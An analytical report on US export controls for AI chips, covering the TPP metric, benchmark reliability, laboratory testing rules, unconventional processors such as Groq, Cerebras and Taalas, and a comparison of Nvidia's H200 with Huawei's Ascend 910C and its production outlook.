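Utilisation can be much lower in inference, even in a record result. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* gives 2,494,310 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300s in the offline scenario, or 8,661 per chip. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so generating a token takes about 74 billion operations. That comes to 641 trillion operations per second on each chip, about 4 per cent of its 4-bit peak. The true share is somewhat higher, because this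 calculation omits the operations used to read the prompts and compare each token with earlier ones.

Low utilisation distorts a comparison only if utilisation differs between the chips. The GB300's TPP is 1.5 times the GB200's, entirely because of faster 4-bit arithmetic. On DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025, the GB300 was 1.45 times as fast, even though most of the arithmetic capacity of both chips was idle. This somewhat supports BIS's practice of counting 4-bit operations, though the GB300 also has more memory, which probably helped. TPP was a much worse guide to the relative speed of the MI300X and the H100, whose makers' software differed more in quality.

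### What the January 2026 laboratory test checks

The January 2026 rule requires tests of a chip's specifications before export, not benchmarks of this kind. The exporter must state the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity within the package and peak power consumption, and explain any changes since launch. A laboratory then certifies that every figure except peak power consumption is "at or below" the stated value, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS.

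BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, to do the tests there and to have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. The laboratory may test a sample that it selects itself, and BIS doesn't set a sample size. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large shipment were faster, the laboratory would have to test about 300 chips at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the faster ones.

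The test therefore checks a chip's specifications, not its useful performance. The laboratory doesn't have to train or run a model, and a chip can't fail because of how it performs on one. The test is mainly useful for catching a shipment of the wrong product, or a chip that someone has modified to run faster than the licence application states.

Confirming the TPP is difficult because BIS defines it as a theoretical peak and doesn't prescribe a method. Suppose a chip has a true TPP of 26,000, above the limit of 21,000, but the exporter states 20,900. If the laboratory ran matrix calculations and reached 73 per cent of the peak, as SemiAnalysis did with the H100, it would measure 18,980, which is below the stated value. To discover the error, it would have to work out how many arithmetic units are active, how many operations each performs per clock cycle and how fast the clock can run. Memory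 capacity is much easier to confirm because the laboratory can fill the memory.

### What an official test would have to fix

A government that wanted to measure useful performance would have to make several choices in advance, and any of them could determine whether a chip passes.

A benchmark for policy purposes would need more than one workload, because the ranking of chips such as the H20 and the H100 depends on the task. A reasonable minimum is one training task, one task with long prompts and one with long answers, plus an agentic task if agents account for most traffic. The inference results should cover several speeds per user, because the GB200 could look three times as good as the B200 at one speed and hardly better at another.

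The simplest rule for software is to test both chips with the latest public versions on a fixed date and record the version numbers. Testing the new chip again after six months would show how much its launch score had understated its performance. The test could let each chip use the fastest number format that meets an accuracy target, as MLPerf does, and also report an 8-bit result. Without the accuracy target, a maker could gain an advantage from a format that damages the model's answers.

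The agency should compare chips in equal numbers, since the GB300's results show how much efficiency a large cluster can lose. But a test on eight chips would miss most of the benefit of a system that connects 72, so the agency could test each chip both in a group of eight and in the largest connected group that its maker sells.

Tuning effort is harder to control. Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark* reports AMD's results from one test after the deadline for the April 2026 round. AMD says that with more time to tune, the MI355X reached 108 per cent of the B200's speed in one scenario and 111 per cent in another. MLCommons didn't verify either figure, but when two chips are close, a little more tuning could plausibly change which one tests faster. The agency could give both makers the same amount of time, though a large company would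 get more done. Alternatively, it could accept only software that ordinary customers use.

Every result also needs a margin of error. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that nine of AMD's partners got results within 4 per cent of AMD's own. Others can therefore repeat a good result, but these partners had AMD's software, so independent teams would probably differ more. Even 4 per cent matters for a limit such as the SCALE Act's, which is 110 per cent of the best qualifying Chinese chip. A chip that measured 107 per cent could be anywhere between 103 and 111 per cent, so the rule would have to specify whether such a chip passes.

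### Measured results in law

The best reason to base a legal limit on measured results is that they reflect how chips perform in real use. A limit based on how fast a chip writes answers for a few users at a time would have covered the H20, which the 2023 rule left uncontrolled.

A chip's peak figures, such as TPP, stay the same unless the maker changes the chip, while its benchmark score can double in a few months. The tests change too. MLCommons (2026) introduced or updated five of the eleven data-centre tests in the April 2026 round to keep up with new models. This makes MLPerf more useful to buyers but less suitable as a legal reference, because a company designing a chip today couldn't know which test it would face in two years. An agency could keep an old test in force, but its results would gradually become less realistic, which would weaken the reason for using it.

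Measurement is also expensive. Quilici and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the AgentX dataset and runs over 1,000 chips that draw about two megawatts. A government could afford that, but small exporters and foreign customs offices could not. They can, however, calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet for free.

Chip makers influence the tests as well. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* thanks employees of Nvidia, AMD and Dell for creating some of them, and StorageReview reports that Nvidia helped to develop MLPerf Endpoints. MLCommons needs the makers' expertise, but they have an interest in which tasks it chooses. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that participants in fixed benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark, which doesn't reflect real use. InferenceX mostly uses public software to avoid this, but developers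 have already made more than 70 changes to public software guided by AgentX. Quilici and colleagues say most of these changes also speed up real work.

These companies all want high scores, but under an export limit a maker would want a low one, and could get it by holding back its best software until it had a licence. An inspector would struggle to prove this, because early software is often slow even when nobody is holding it back. AMD, which had no such motive, nearly doubled its throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in under two months. A maker could also decline to take part in a voluntary benchmark, so a legal test would have to treat a missing result as a failure.

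A benchmark score shows only the least a chip can do, because better software may raise it, whereas no software can push a chip beyond its peak figures. Peak arithmetic, memory and interconnect figures are therefore the better basis for export limits. Officials could still treat a high score as grounds for controlling a chip that is within the limits on paper, but never a low score as grounds for releasing one that exceeds them. A maker would then gain nothing by holding back software for an over-limit chip, though it could still hide the strength of a chip just under the limits until customers or independent testers measured it. Exporters would also need to know in advance which test and score trigger control, or they couldn't tell which chips they were free to sell.

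## Judging processors that the usual measures do not fit

Peak figures can serve as limits only if every chip has them. GPUs and TPUs do, because they keep a model's weights in memory beside the processor and multiply them in standard number formats. Several newer designs work differently, and the big GPU makers have begun to buy them. Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for the assets of Groq, an American chip company, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*. AMD has completed its purchase of Taalas, a Canadian start-up, for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) on the Russian-language site ixbt.com.

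### Groq's chip against a GPU

Groq's chips hold a model's weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself that GPUs use only for small caches. SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than the DRAM in a GPU's main memory, so each chip can hold very little data.

Groq (2024) lists its first chip at 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 188 trillion on 16-bit numbers. These rates give TPPs of 6,000 and 3,008, and BIS counts the higher one. For the newer Groq 3, StorageReview gives 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 9,600, and NVIDIA gives the memory figures. The table compares both Groq chips with the H200 for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion 8-bit weights.

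| | Groq, first chip | Groq 3 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,000 | 9,600 | 15,832 |
| Memory that holds the weights (GB) | 0.23 | 0.5 | 141 |
| Bandwidth to that memory (GB/s) | 80,000 | 150,000 | 4,800 |
| Share of it that counts as DRAM bandwidth | none | none | all |
| Chips needed to hold the model | 2,918 | 1,342 | 5 |
| TPP of that many chips | 17.5 million | 12.9 million | 79,160 |

These are minimum numbers of chips, and they leave no room for users' conversations. Argonne National Laboratory has a full rack of Groq's first chips. ALCF's *System Overview* describes the rack as nine servers with eight cards each. Together, its chips hold less than 17 gigabytes, about an eighth of what one H200 holds.

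Groq 3 is well within the TPP and memory-bandwidth limits for case-by-case review under the American rule of January 2026. Its TPP is less than half the limit of 21,000, and its 150 terabytes per second of on-chip bandwidth don't count towards the limit of 6.5, which covers only DRAM. BIS's summary of the rule would exclude the chip only because Nvidia launched it two months after the rule.

The April 2025 limits would also cover Groq 3, because they included a limit of 1,100 gigabytes per second on links to other chips and Groq 3 has 2,500. A designer can't easily reduce the link speed, since a chip with so little memory has to share every large model with hundreds of others. The November 2026 limit on data centres is even stricter. The 1,342 chips needed to hold the model exceed the allowance of 12 million aggregate TPP, while five H200s use less than 1 per cent of it.

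A Groq 3 rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5, an ordinary type of DRAM, which is enough to hold the whole model. But if the model were stored there, the chips would have to wait for that slower memory and would lose their main advantage. Any direct connection to the DDR5 would also count as DRAM bandwidth.

Replacing DRAM bandwidth with on-chip bandwidth in the rule would create a new error by overstating Groq 3's speed. By the roofline model, Groq 3 needs only 8 operations per byte to reach its peak arithmetic rate, compared with 412 for the H200, so it should write text extremely fast. A rack of 256 chips could in theory read a model with 31 billion 8-bit weights about 1.2 million times per second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports 11,000 tokens per second on a model of that size, less than 1 per cent of the theoretical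 figure. Something other than memory must limit the speed, most likely the time taken to pass results between chips.

Nvidia sells Groq 3 as a companion to its Rubin GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, according to 3DTested. The GPUs read the prompt and compare each new token with earlier ones, while the Groq chips do most of the remaining work of writing the answer. ServeTheHome reports that this combination is up to five times as fast as GPUs alone at the highest speeds per user, although GPUs alone remain more efficient when total output matters more than speed. Jon Peddie Research suggests that such mixed systems could become standard. If so, an official would have to ask what a new chip adds to the hardware the buyer already owns, and a modest TPP could be misleading.

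### A chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras, another American company, also uses SRAM but makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory and is 57 times the size of an H100 (Willison 2024, *28th August 2024*). Sixteen WSE-3s would hold the 671-billion-weight model.

Groq's design spreads a model over more than a thousand chips, while this one is a single wafer of about 46,400 square millimetres, equal to 57 H100 dies of 814 square millimetres each. It would reach the TPP threshold of 4,800 with a performance density of only 0.1, compared with 19.4 for the H100. A wafer-sized chip can therefore fall into category 3A090.a even if its arithmetic is very slow for its size. Because a count of chips means very little for this design, an analyst comparing it with GPUs should use complete systems that run the same model, or divide performance by power or silicon area.

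### When there is no clear operation or bit length

Some processors calculate inside the memory. Digital versions cause few problems for the TPP formula, because they still multiply numbers of a known length. Analogue versions are harder to classify. A typical one stores each weight as the conductance of a cell and applies the inputs as voltages. Each cell passes a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire. Optical processors can do similar calculations using the intensity of light.

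An official can still count the operations of a chip that computes with voltages or light. One step across a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells does the work of a million multiply-accumulate computations. But voltages and light have no bit length; only the converters that turn digital numbers into signals and back have one. Using the converters' bit length would give a definite answer, but it could overstate the chip's precision because noise may make the last few bits meaningless.

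The way a chip feeds in its numbers can also change its TPP. Suppose a chip multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights, but feeds in each input one bit at a time over eight steps. If an exporter counts each step as an operation, instead of counting all eight as one, the rate is eight times as high. The bit length is still 8 because the weights have 8 bits, so the TPP is also eight times as high. BIS could prevent this by specifying that only complete multiplications count.

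Taalas departs furthest from the usual design by wiring one model's weights permanently into the silicon. Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In the company's own tests, the chip produced 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The chip needs no separate memory for the weights, so it has no memory bandwidth of the usual kind. Most of its weights have 3 or 6 bits, which somewhat lowers the quality of the answers.

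The chip's speed gives a rough lower limit for its TPP. Eight billion weights at two operations each, 17,000 times per second, come to 272 trillion operations per second. The formula multiplies this by the bit length of the weight or the input, whichever is longer. A bit length of 3 gives 816 and 6 gives 1,632, but 8-bit inputs would raise the result to 2,176 and 16-bit inputs to 4,352. Depending on the bit length, the HC1 could be below all three TPP thresholds for data-centre chips or close to the highest. To match its speed with 3-bit weights, a GPU would need a memory bandwidth of at least 51 terabytes per second, more than ten times the H200's.

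None of these figures reflects the HC1's main limitation, which is that it can't run another model or train one. Users can make small adjustments, but according to Bajic, turning a new model into silicon takes two months. For export purposes, the model such a chip contains matters most. A fast copy of a small model that anyone can download gives the buyer little new capability. Bajic plans to put a leading model on the next generation, and exporting that chip would be more like exporting the model itself.

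### Are operations on different designs comparable?

Analysts could track each type of design by what limits it, instead of looking for a common measure. For GPUs, the limit is often the share of peak performance that software achieves. For Groq, it is the amount of memory per chip, and for Cerebras, it is partly the capacity of its manufacturer, TSMC, to make wafer-sized chips. A separate profile for each design would cover the chip, how companies design and manufacture it, and how operators use it. Analysts would then estimate what would happen if one of these limits were eased.

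This can reveal changes that TPP does not capture. If Groq doubled its memory per chip without changing the arithmetic, 671 chips would hold the large model instead of 1,342. Their total TPP would be 6.4 million, well under the limit of 12 million, but they could still run the same model.

One argument for separate profiles is that operations on different chip designs aren't comparable. The South Korean company FuriosaAI, for example, builds its chip around tensor contractions, which multiply grids of numbers with more than two dimensions. Supporters of this argument say that each of the chip's operations does more work than a GPU operation.

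A small example suggests that operation counts for FuriosaAI's design and a GPU are comparable as long as the number format is the same. Multiplying a 10 × 20 × 30 grid of numbers by a 30 × 40 grid takes 240,000 multiplications. A GPU can rearrange the first grid into 200 rows of 30 and do the calculation with the same number of multiplications. FuriosaAI's design may reread its data less often and so achieve more of its peak performance, but that is a difference in utilisation rather than in the number of operations.

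The claim is more convincing for the other designs. An analogue operation may be less accurate than a digital one with the same nominal bit length, and the HC1's operations are useful only for one model. So an analyst can compare how many operations different chips perform, but shouldn't assume that chips with equal peak rates are equally useful.

Critics can reply that GPU-like chips still supply most AI computing, so the usual measures work where they matter most. DonanımHaber reports that AMD bought Taalas but still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models. Groq 3 racks also add little arithmetic capacity. ServeTheHome puts one rack at 315 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, the same as about 159 H200s. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of China's stock was 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and increasing that by 1 per cent would take about 157 racks, or 40,000 chips.

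This is a good reason to keep TPP for estimates of total computing power and for training, which GPUs and TPUs dominate. The reason is weaker for inference, because a share measured in operations understates the contribution of chips whose advantage is memory. Separate profiles would help analysts predict such changes, but they would be awkward as a legal test because officials would first have to decide which type a chip belongs to, and a system that combines Groq chips with GPUs would fall under two types.

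### General-purpose processors above the limits

The measures can also cover chips that officials didn't mean to control. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that some CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers, exceed the American limits. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 may need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors may need an expedited one. BIS didn't list CPUs among the chips the rule covers, but the rule applies to any chip that exceeds the thresholds.

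CPUs have reached these levels because designers are adding circuits for matrix arithmetic. These circuits let a server run AI models without sending data to a separate chip. Alibaba Cloud, for example, advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for inference.

CPU makers rarely publish a figure for operations per second, so CSET calculated it by multiplying the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But a CPU has more than one clock speed. Take a processor with 64 cores, 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle and 1,500 square millimetres of silicon:

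- At a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its performance density 1.3, so it needs no licence under either 3A090 category.
- At 2.9 gigahertz, a speed that all cores can reach together, its TPP is about 3,040 and its performance density 2.0, which puts it in 3A090.b.

CSET used the higher speed where makers published one. This fits the rule's use of a theoretical maximum, but CSET asked BIS for clear guidance.

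BIS could also exempt CPUs. CSET warns that this would give China more chips for inference and free its AI chips for developing new models. An exemption would need a definition of a CPU. CSET counts the D1 as one, although Tesla designed it for training AI, and other companies could add general-purpose cores to an AI chip to qualify for the exemption. Keeping the controls would probably lead Intel and AMD to sell versions with the matrix circuits disabled, while Chinese customers might switch to domestic CPUs.

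A limit that required both a high TPP and a high DRAM bandwidth would exclude most CPUs, which use slower memory, but it would also exclude Groq's chips. The screening of chip designs has a similar gap. According to CSET, factories had to look for designs with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. CPUs rarely have such memory, and the designs from Groq, Cerebras and Taalas don't need it. The HC1 has about 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so it would meet only one of the two conditions.

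### Which specifications mark out an AI chip?

Researchers have not settled which specifications best identify chips suited to large-scale AI. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list this as an open question in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, along with how AI use of powerful hardware differs from scientific, business and casual use. They want a definition that covers the chips of concern but excludes the vast majority of other computing hardware. They also leave open the effect of replacing a few strong chips with many weak ones.

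Links between chips are an obvious candidate for a limit, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing ordinary high-performance computing. Better methods for training over slow connections could also make any such limit less useful.

Memory capacity may deserve more attention than American rules give it. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, because the chips also store each weight's correction and other running values. A model with 671 billion weights would then need at least 77 H200s or 21,472 Groq 3 chips. Capacity therefore separates a chip suited to training from one built for inference much more clearly than TPP does, where the H200 leads by only 65 per cent. But capacity alone is not enough, because an ordinary server can have a lot of slow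 memory, so a rule would have to combine it with bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

### Equivalence clauses, rulings and workload tests

An equivalence clause covers any chip that matches a named one, whatever its design. The US government's April 2025 notice to Nvidia, for example, covered any chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Read literally, the notice covers Groq 3 because the wording doesn't mention DRAM. It might also cover a gaming graphics card if officials counted its small on-chip caches. The clause should therefore specify bandwidth to whatever memory holds the model's weights, and require enough capacity in a complete system to hold a model of a stated size. Even then, an exporter with an analogue or hard-wired chip might not know whether the chip matches.

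Case-by-case rulings handle such chips better because an official can ask what the chip is for and, for a Taalas chip, which model it contains. But they are slower and harder for companies to predict, and the number of applications could grow quickly if makers start producing a new chip for every model. Publishing the reasoning behind each ruling would reduce the delay and uncertainty, since later applicants could follow the earlier decisions.

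A test on a stated workload avoids the need to define an operation or a bit length. NVIDIA cites a test by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, in which Groq 3 generated 3,400 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model and a context of 100,000 tokens. This was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares three unusual designs running Llama 3.1 8B, and gives speeds per user of about 17,000 tokens per second for Taalas, 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq.

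Speeds per user don't show how much hardware each system needs. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B fits on one Cerebras wafer but needs at least 35 of Groq's first chips. It also fits on a single H200, which has enough memory bandwidth to write up to 600 tokens per second for one user. An official test would have to record the number of chips and the total output as well as the speed. It would also have to record the accuracy of the answers, because the HC1 stores its weights in few bits, which may reduce accuracy. Hard-wired chips would need special treatment, because the HC1, however fast, would fail any test that used a model other than the one built into it.

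The existing limits can remain the first check for any chip with a clear operation and bit length, with an equivalence clause for designs that keep the weights on the processor. Officials could then rule individually on the few remaining analogue, optical and hard-wired chips, where a workload test would be most useful as evidence. They could also rule individually to exempt a CPU that exceeds a limit only because of its matrix circuits, without exempting every product its maker calls a CPU.

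## A worked case: the H200 and Huawei's chips

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. According to a single unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump had concluded that the security risk was fairly low because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance.

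Officials reportedly based this judgement on the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. They found that it performed as well as the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. They also had a commercial aim, which Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* describes as keeping Chinese developers tied to American technology while American buyers stayed about 18 months ahead.

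These two arguments are in some tension. If Huawei's products are as good as the H200, selling the H200 to China gives it little, but Chinese companies also have little reason to buy it. Nvidia's software could explain why they would. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025) reports that Chinese internet companies still preferred the H20 to domestic chips with faster arithmetic, because leaving CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, means rewriting code.

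Nvidia said in a statement that offering the H200 to vetted customers "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (The Express Tribune, 2025). Huang had argued that shutting American chip makers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, and called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, replied that a policy of selling chips slightly better than China's best rewards American companies for exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. In his own analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, he concludes that Huawei is falling further behind.

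### The chips on paper

Reuters gives the 910C a TPP of 12,032, or 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Two other sources give similar figures. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Huawei's chips for scientific computing, lists 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each of the chip's two dies, or a TPP of about 12,125 for both. Huawei's engineers report speeds per unit of peak performance, which imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 12,000.

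An analyst could easily halve the chip's specifications by mistake, because the study's figures of 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth also apply to only one die. The table uses figures for the whole chip. Its last two rows repeat the earlier example of a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights and assume peak rates.

| | Ascend 910C | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
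| TPP | 12,032 | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 128 | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Seconds to read a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tokens written per second for one user | 46 | 57 | 48 | 69 |

The H200 has 32 per cent more arithmetic throughput than the 910C, 50 per cent more memory bandwidth and 10 per cent more memory capacity.

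The H200's lead in arithmetic is larger for some work. McGuire points out that Huawei's best chips in 2025 had no native support for the FP8 format. The 910C reaches its 8-bit peak only with integers, which suit inference better than training. A developer who trains in FP8 gets up to 1,979 trillion operations per second on an H200, but would have to use 16-bit numbers on a 910C and get at most 752 trillion, which makes the H200 2.6 times as fast. Most developers still trained in 16-bit formats in 2025, so the H200's 16-bit lead of 32 per cent was the fairer figure for training when Trump made the decision, but it will become less accurate as 8-bit training spreads.

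### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, say that Huawei's chips are a generation behind Nvidia's but that its system is arguably a generation ahead. The system fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and 4 with switches, and optical links connect every chip to every other. The table combines the paper's ratios with totals calculated from single-chip specifications.

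| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio of the systems | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 | |
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | 289 | 180 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Power | | | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Patel and colleagues round Huawei's total up to 300 petaFLOP/s and call it almost double Nvidia's. The advantage is closer to 60 per cent, which also fits their estimate that Huawei's system uses 2.5 times as much power per operation.

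Huawei's lead also depends on the number format. In FP8, the NVL72 reaches 360 petaFLOP/s, while the CloudMatrix has to use 16-bit arithmetic and reaches 289. In 4-bit work, the NVL72 reaches 720, while the CloudMatrix reaches 578 using 8-bit integers. Nvidia's system is about 25 per cent faster in both cases. The officials' finding that the two systems perform equally well is reasonable as a rough average, although Huawei needs far more chips and power to achieve that performance.

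Opponents of the sale mostly accept that the CloudMatrix is powerful. In a letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on China (2025) published four days after the announcement, Moolenaar concedes that the system beats the NVL72 on a single-server benchmark but objects that it uses more than five times as many chips. McGuire said that government analysts had assumed since 2024 that China could link its chips without losing performance. He thinks the number of such systems Huawei can build is what matters.

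This objection is convincing because the administration was deciding whether to sell H200s, not NVL72s. A CloudMatrix has the arithmetic performance of 292 H200s and the memory bandwidth of 256. It shows that a Chinese company can assemble one very fast system. But if China has too few chips to build as many systems as it wants, each imported H200 still adds to its total computing power.

Power use is a weaker objection. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity and is short only of chips, so an inefficient system costs its owner more money but doesn't limit how many systems the owner can run.

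### Measured results

The main public benchmarks leave out Chinese chips, so most evidence of how the 910C performs comes from Huawei, its customers or its critics.

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei, report the most favourable results in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit integers and measured 6,688 tokens per second per chip for reading prompts and 1,943 for writing answers, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. When they required less than 15 milliseconds, the writing rate fell to 538. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active weights per token, so the prompt-reading rate corresponds to about a third of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, which is respectable.

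They also claim that the 910C produces more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic than Nvidia's H100 and H800 do in published results. The 910C could still be slower than the H100, which has a 32 per cent higher peak and so would produce 32 per cent more tokens at equal efficiency. The comparison also favours the 910C when the chips are writing answers, because that depends mainly on memory and the 910C has 26 per cent more memory bandwidth per unit of peak arithmetic than the H100.

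An independent user had a much harder time. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) ran two large models on 16 Ascend 910 devices with 64 gigabytes of memory each, which could be 910Bs or single dies of 910Cs. Yu had to make twelve changes to the Ascend software's source code before both models worked properly. One fault silently corrupted the output when Yu split the model's layers between two groups of devices. Yu also turned off several speed optimizations because they caused errors, and had to restart the service when device faults stopped it under heavy use.

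With these changes, the second model matched or exceeded its reference scores on questions about images, so the hardware could do the work correctly. Yu didn't run the same test on Nvidia chips, so the study doesn't measure how much slower the Ascends were. But it shows why peak figures, and even Huawei's own measurements, may overstate what an ordinary customer gets.

McGuire relies on DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an Nvidia chip, which is the H100 in his main text but the H200 in an appendix. The 910C has 96 per cent of the H100's memory bandwidth, so a result of 60 per cent against the H100 would suggest weak software or low utilisation. It has only 67 per cent of the H200's bandwidth, so slower memory could explain most of the gap if the comparison was with the H200. McGuire uses the figure as evidence about training but doesn't specify which task it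 measures.

ChinaTalk goes further, calling the 910C slightly worse than the H20 for training. It gives no measurement, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the specifications. The 910C has five times the H20's arithmetic performance, so if an H20 achieved 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit training, a 910C would have to fall below 8 per cent to be slower. DeepSeek's figure, which compares the 910C with the H100, would make the 910C about four times as fast as the H20, assuming similar utilisation on the two Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's description fits writing answers much better, since the 910C has 20 per cent less memory bandwidth than the H20. It could also be true of long training runs that keep failing on Huawei's hardware, but ChinaTalk doesn't make that argument.

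Analysts therefore differ partly because they measure different things. The 32 per cent lead that Phillips-Robins and Tan give comes from comparing peak rates, while DeepSeek's result implies a lead of about 67 per cent on whatever task it ran. The evidence suggests that the H200 is between a third and two-thirds faster for work limited by arithmetic, and at least 50 per cent faster for work limited by memory. A customer without Huawei's engineering support could see a larger difference.

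### The Chinese regulators' comparison

Chinese officials made their own comparison three months before the American decision. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, that regulators had asked domestic chip makers how their products compared with the chips Nvidia made for China. The regulators concluded that Chinese processors were as good as or better than the Nvidia products that export controls allowed. CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* names Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu as makers of the domestic chips.

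Other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same report, and its conclusion came from one unnamed person. The newspaper also revised part of its text, which had first suggested that China had told companies to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carries a correction and describes an order to stop testing and buying one product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

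The regulators' conclusion is plausible for arithmetic performance. Reuters lists TPPs of 5,120 for Huawei's older 910B and 4,493 for Cambricon's Siyuan 590, both about twice the H20's. The conclusion is wrong for memory bandwidth, where the H20 beats even the 910C. The regulators also got their information from companies that would gain from a ban on Nvidia's chips, and Beijing had already told publicly owned data centres to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers.

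The regulators' comparison did not include the H200, which American rules still barred at the time. An official who cited the comparison in December as proof that China could match the H200 would have been using the wrong reference chip.

### Production and foreign-made parts

How much the H200 would add to China's computing power depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The table converts three estimates of 910C production in 2026 into the number of H200s with the same total TPP. It treats "a few million" as 3 million and assumes that China imports 900,000 H200s, roughly what CNAS thinks the January 2026 rule would allow.

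| Estimate of 910C production in 2026 | Equivalent in H200s | Total with 900,000 H200s, relative to 910Cs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 228,000 | 4.9 times |
| 600,000 (Bloomberg) | 456,000 | 3.0 times |
| 3 million (US officials) | 2.28 million | 1.4 times |

If the officials' estimate was right, the sale would be a moderate addition to a large domestic supply. If either of the other estimates was right, it would at least triple the supply. Which estimate is right matters much more than whether the H200 is 32 or 67 per cent faster.

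Later evidence does not support the officials' estimate. If Huawei kept shipping at the rate reported for the first half of 2026, it would ship just over 1.1 million accelerators of all models that year. McGuire had assumed 1 million in his middle scenario, half of them 910Cs and half from the next generation.

McGuire's estimate of the benefit to China also needs adjusting. He calculated that the sales would give China at least two to three extra years of progress in computing power, but he assumed exports of 3 million H200s in 2026. He published this before BIS wrote its rule, and CNAS estimates the rule's volume limit at less than a third of that number.

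It is also unclear how many 910Cs China can make without foreign parts. Moolenaar's letter cites the analysis firm TechInsights, which found components from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. They also estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Neither stock would be enough for 3 million 910Cs, so Huawei would have needed new supplies of both dies and memory.

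It might get them eventually. Patel and colleagues think China's chip industry is underestimated, and expected SMIC, its leading contract manufacturer, to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers per month by the end of 2025. But the number of finished chips also depends on the supply of memory. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Other writers quote SemiAnalysis as forecasting about 800,000 chips for the same year. That figure may leave out the memory shortage, since 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 910Cs at two dies each.

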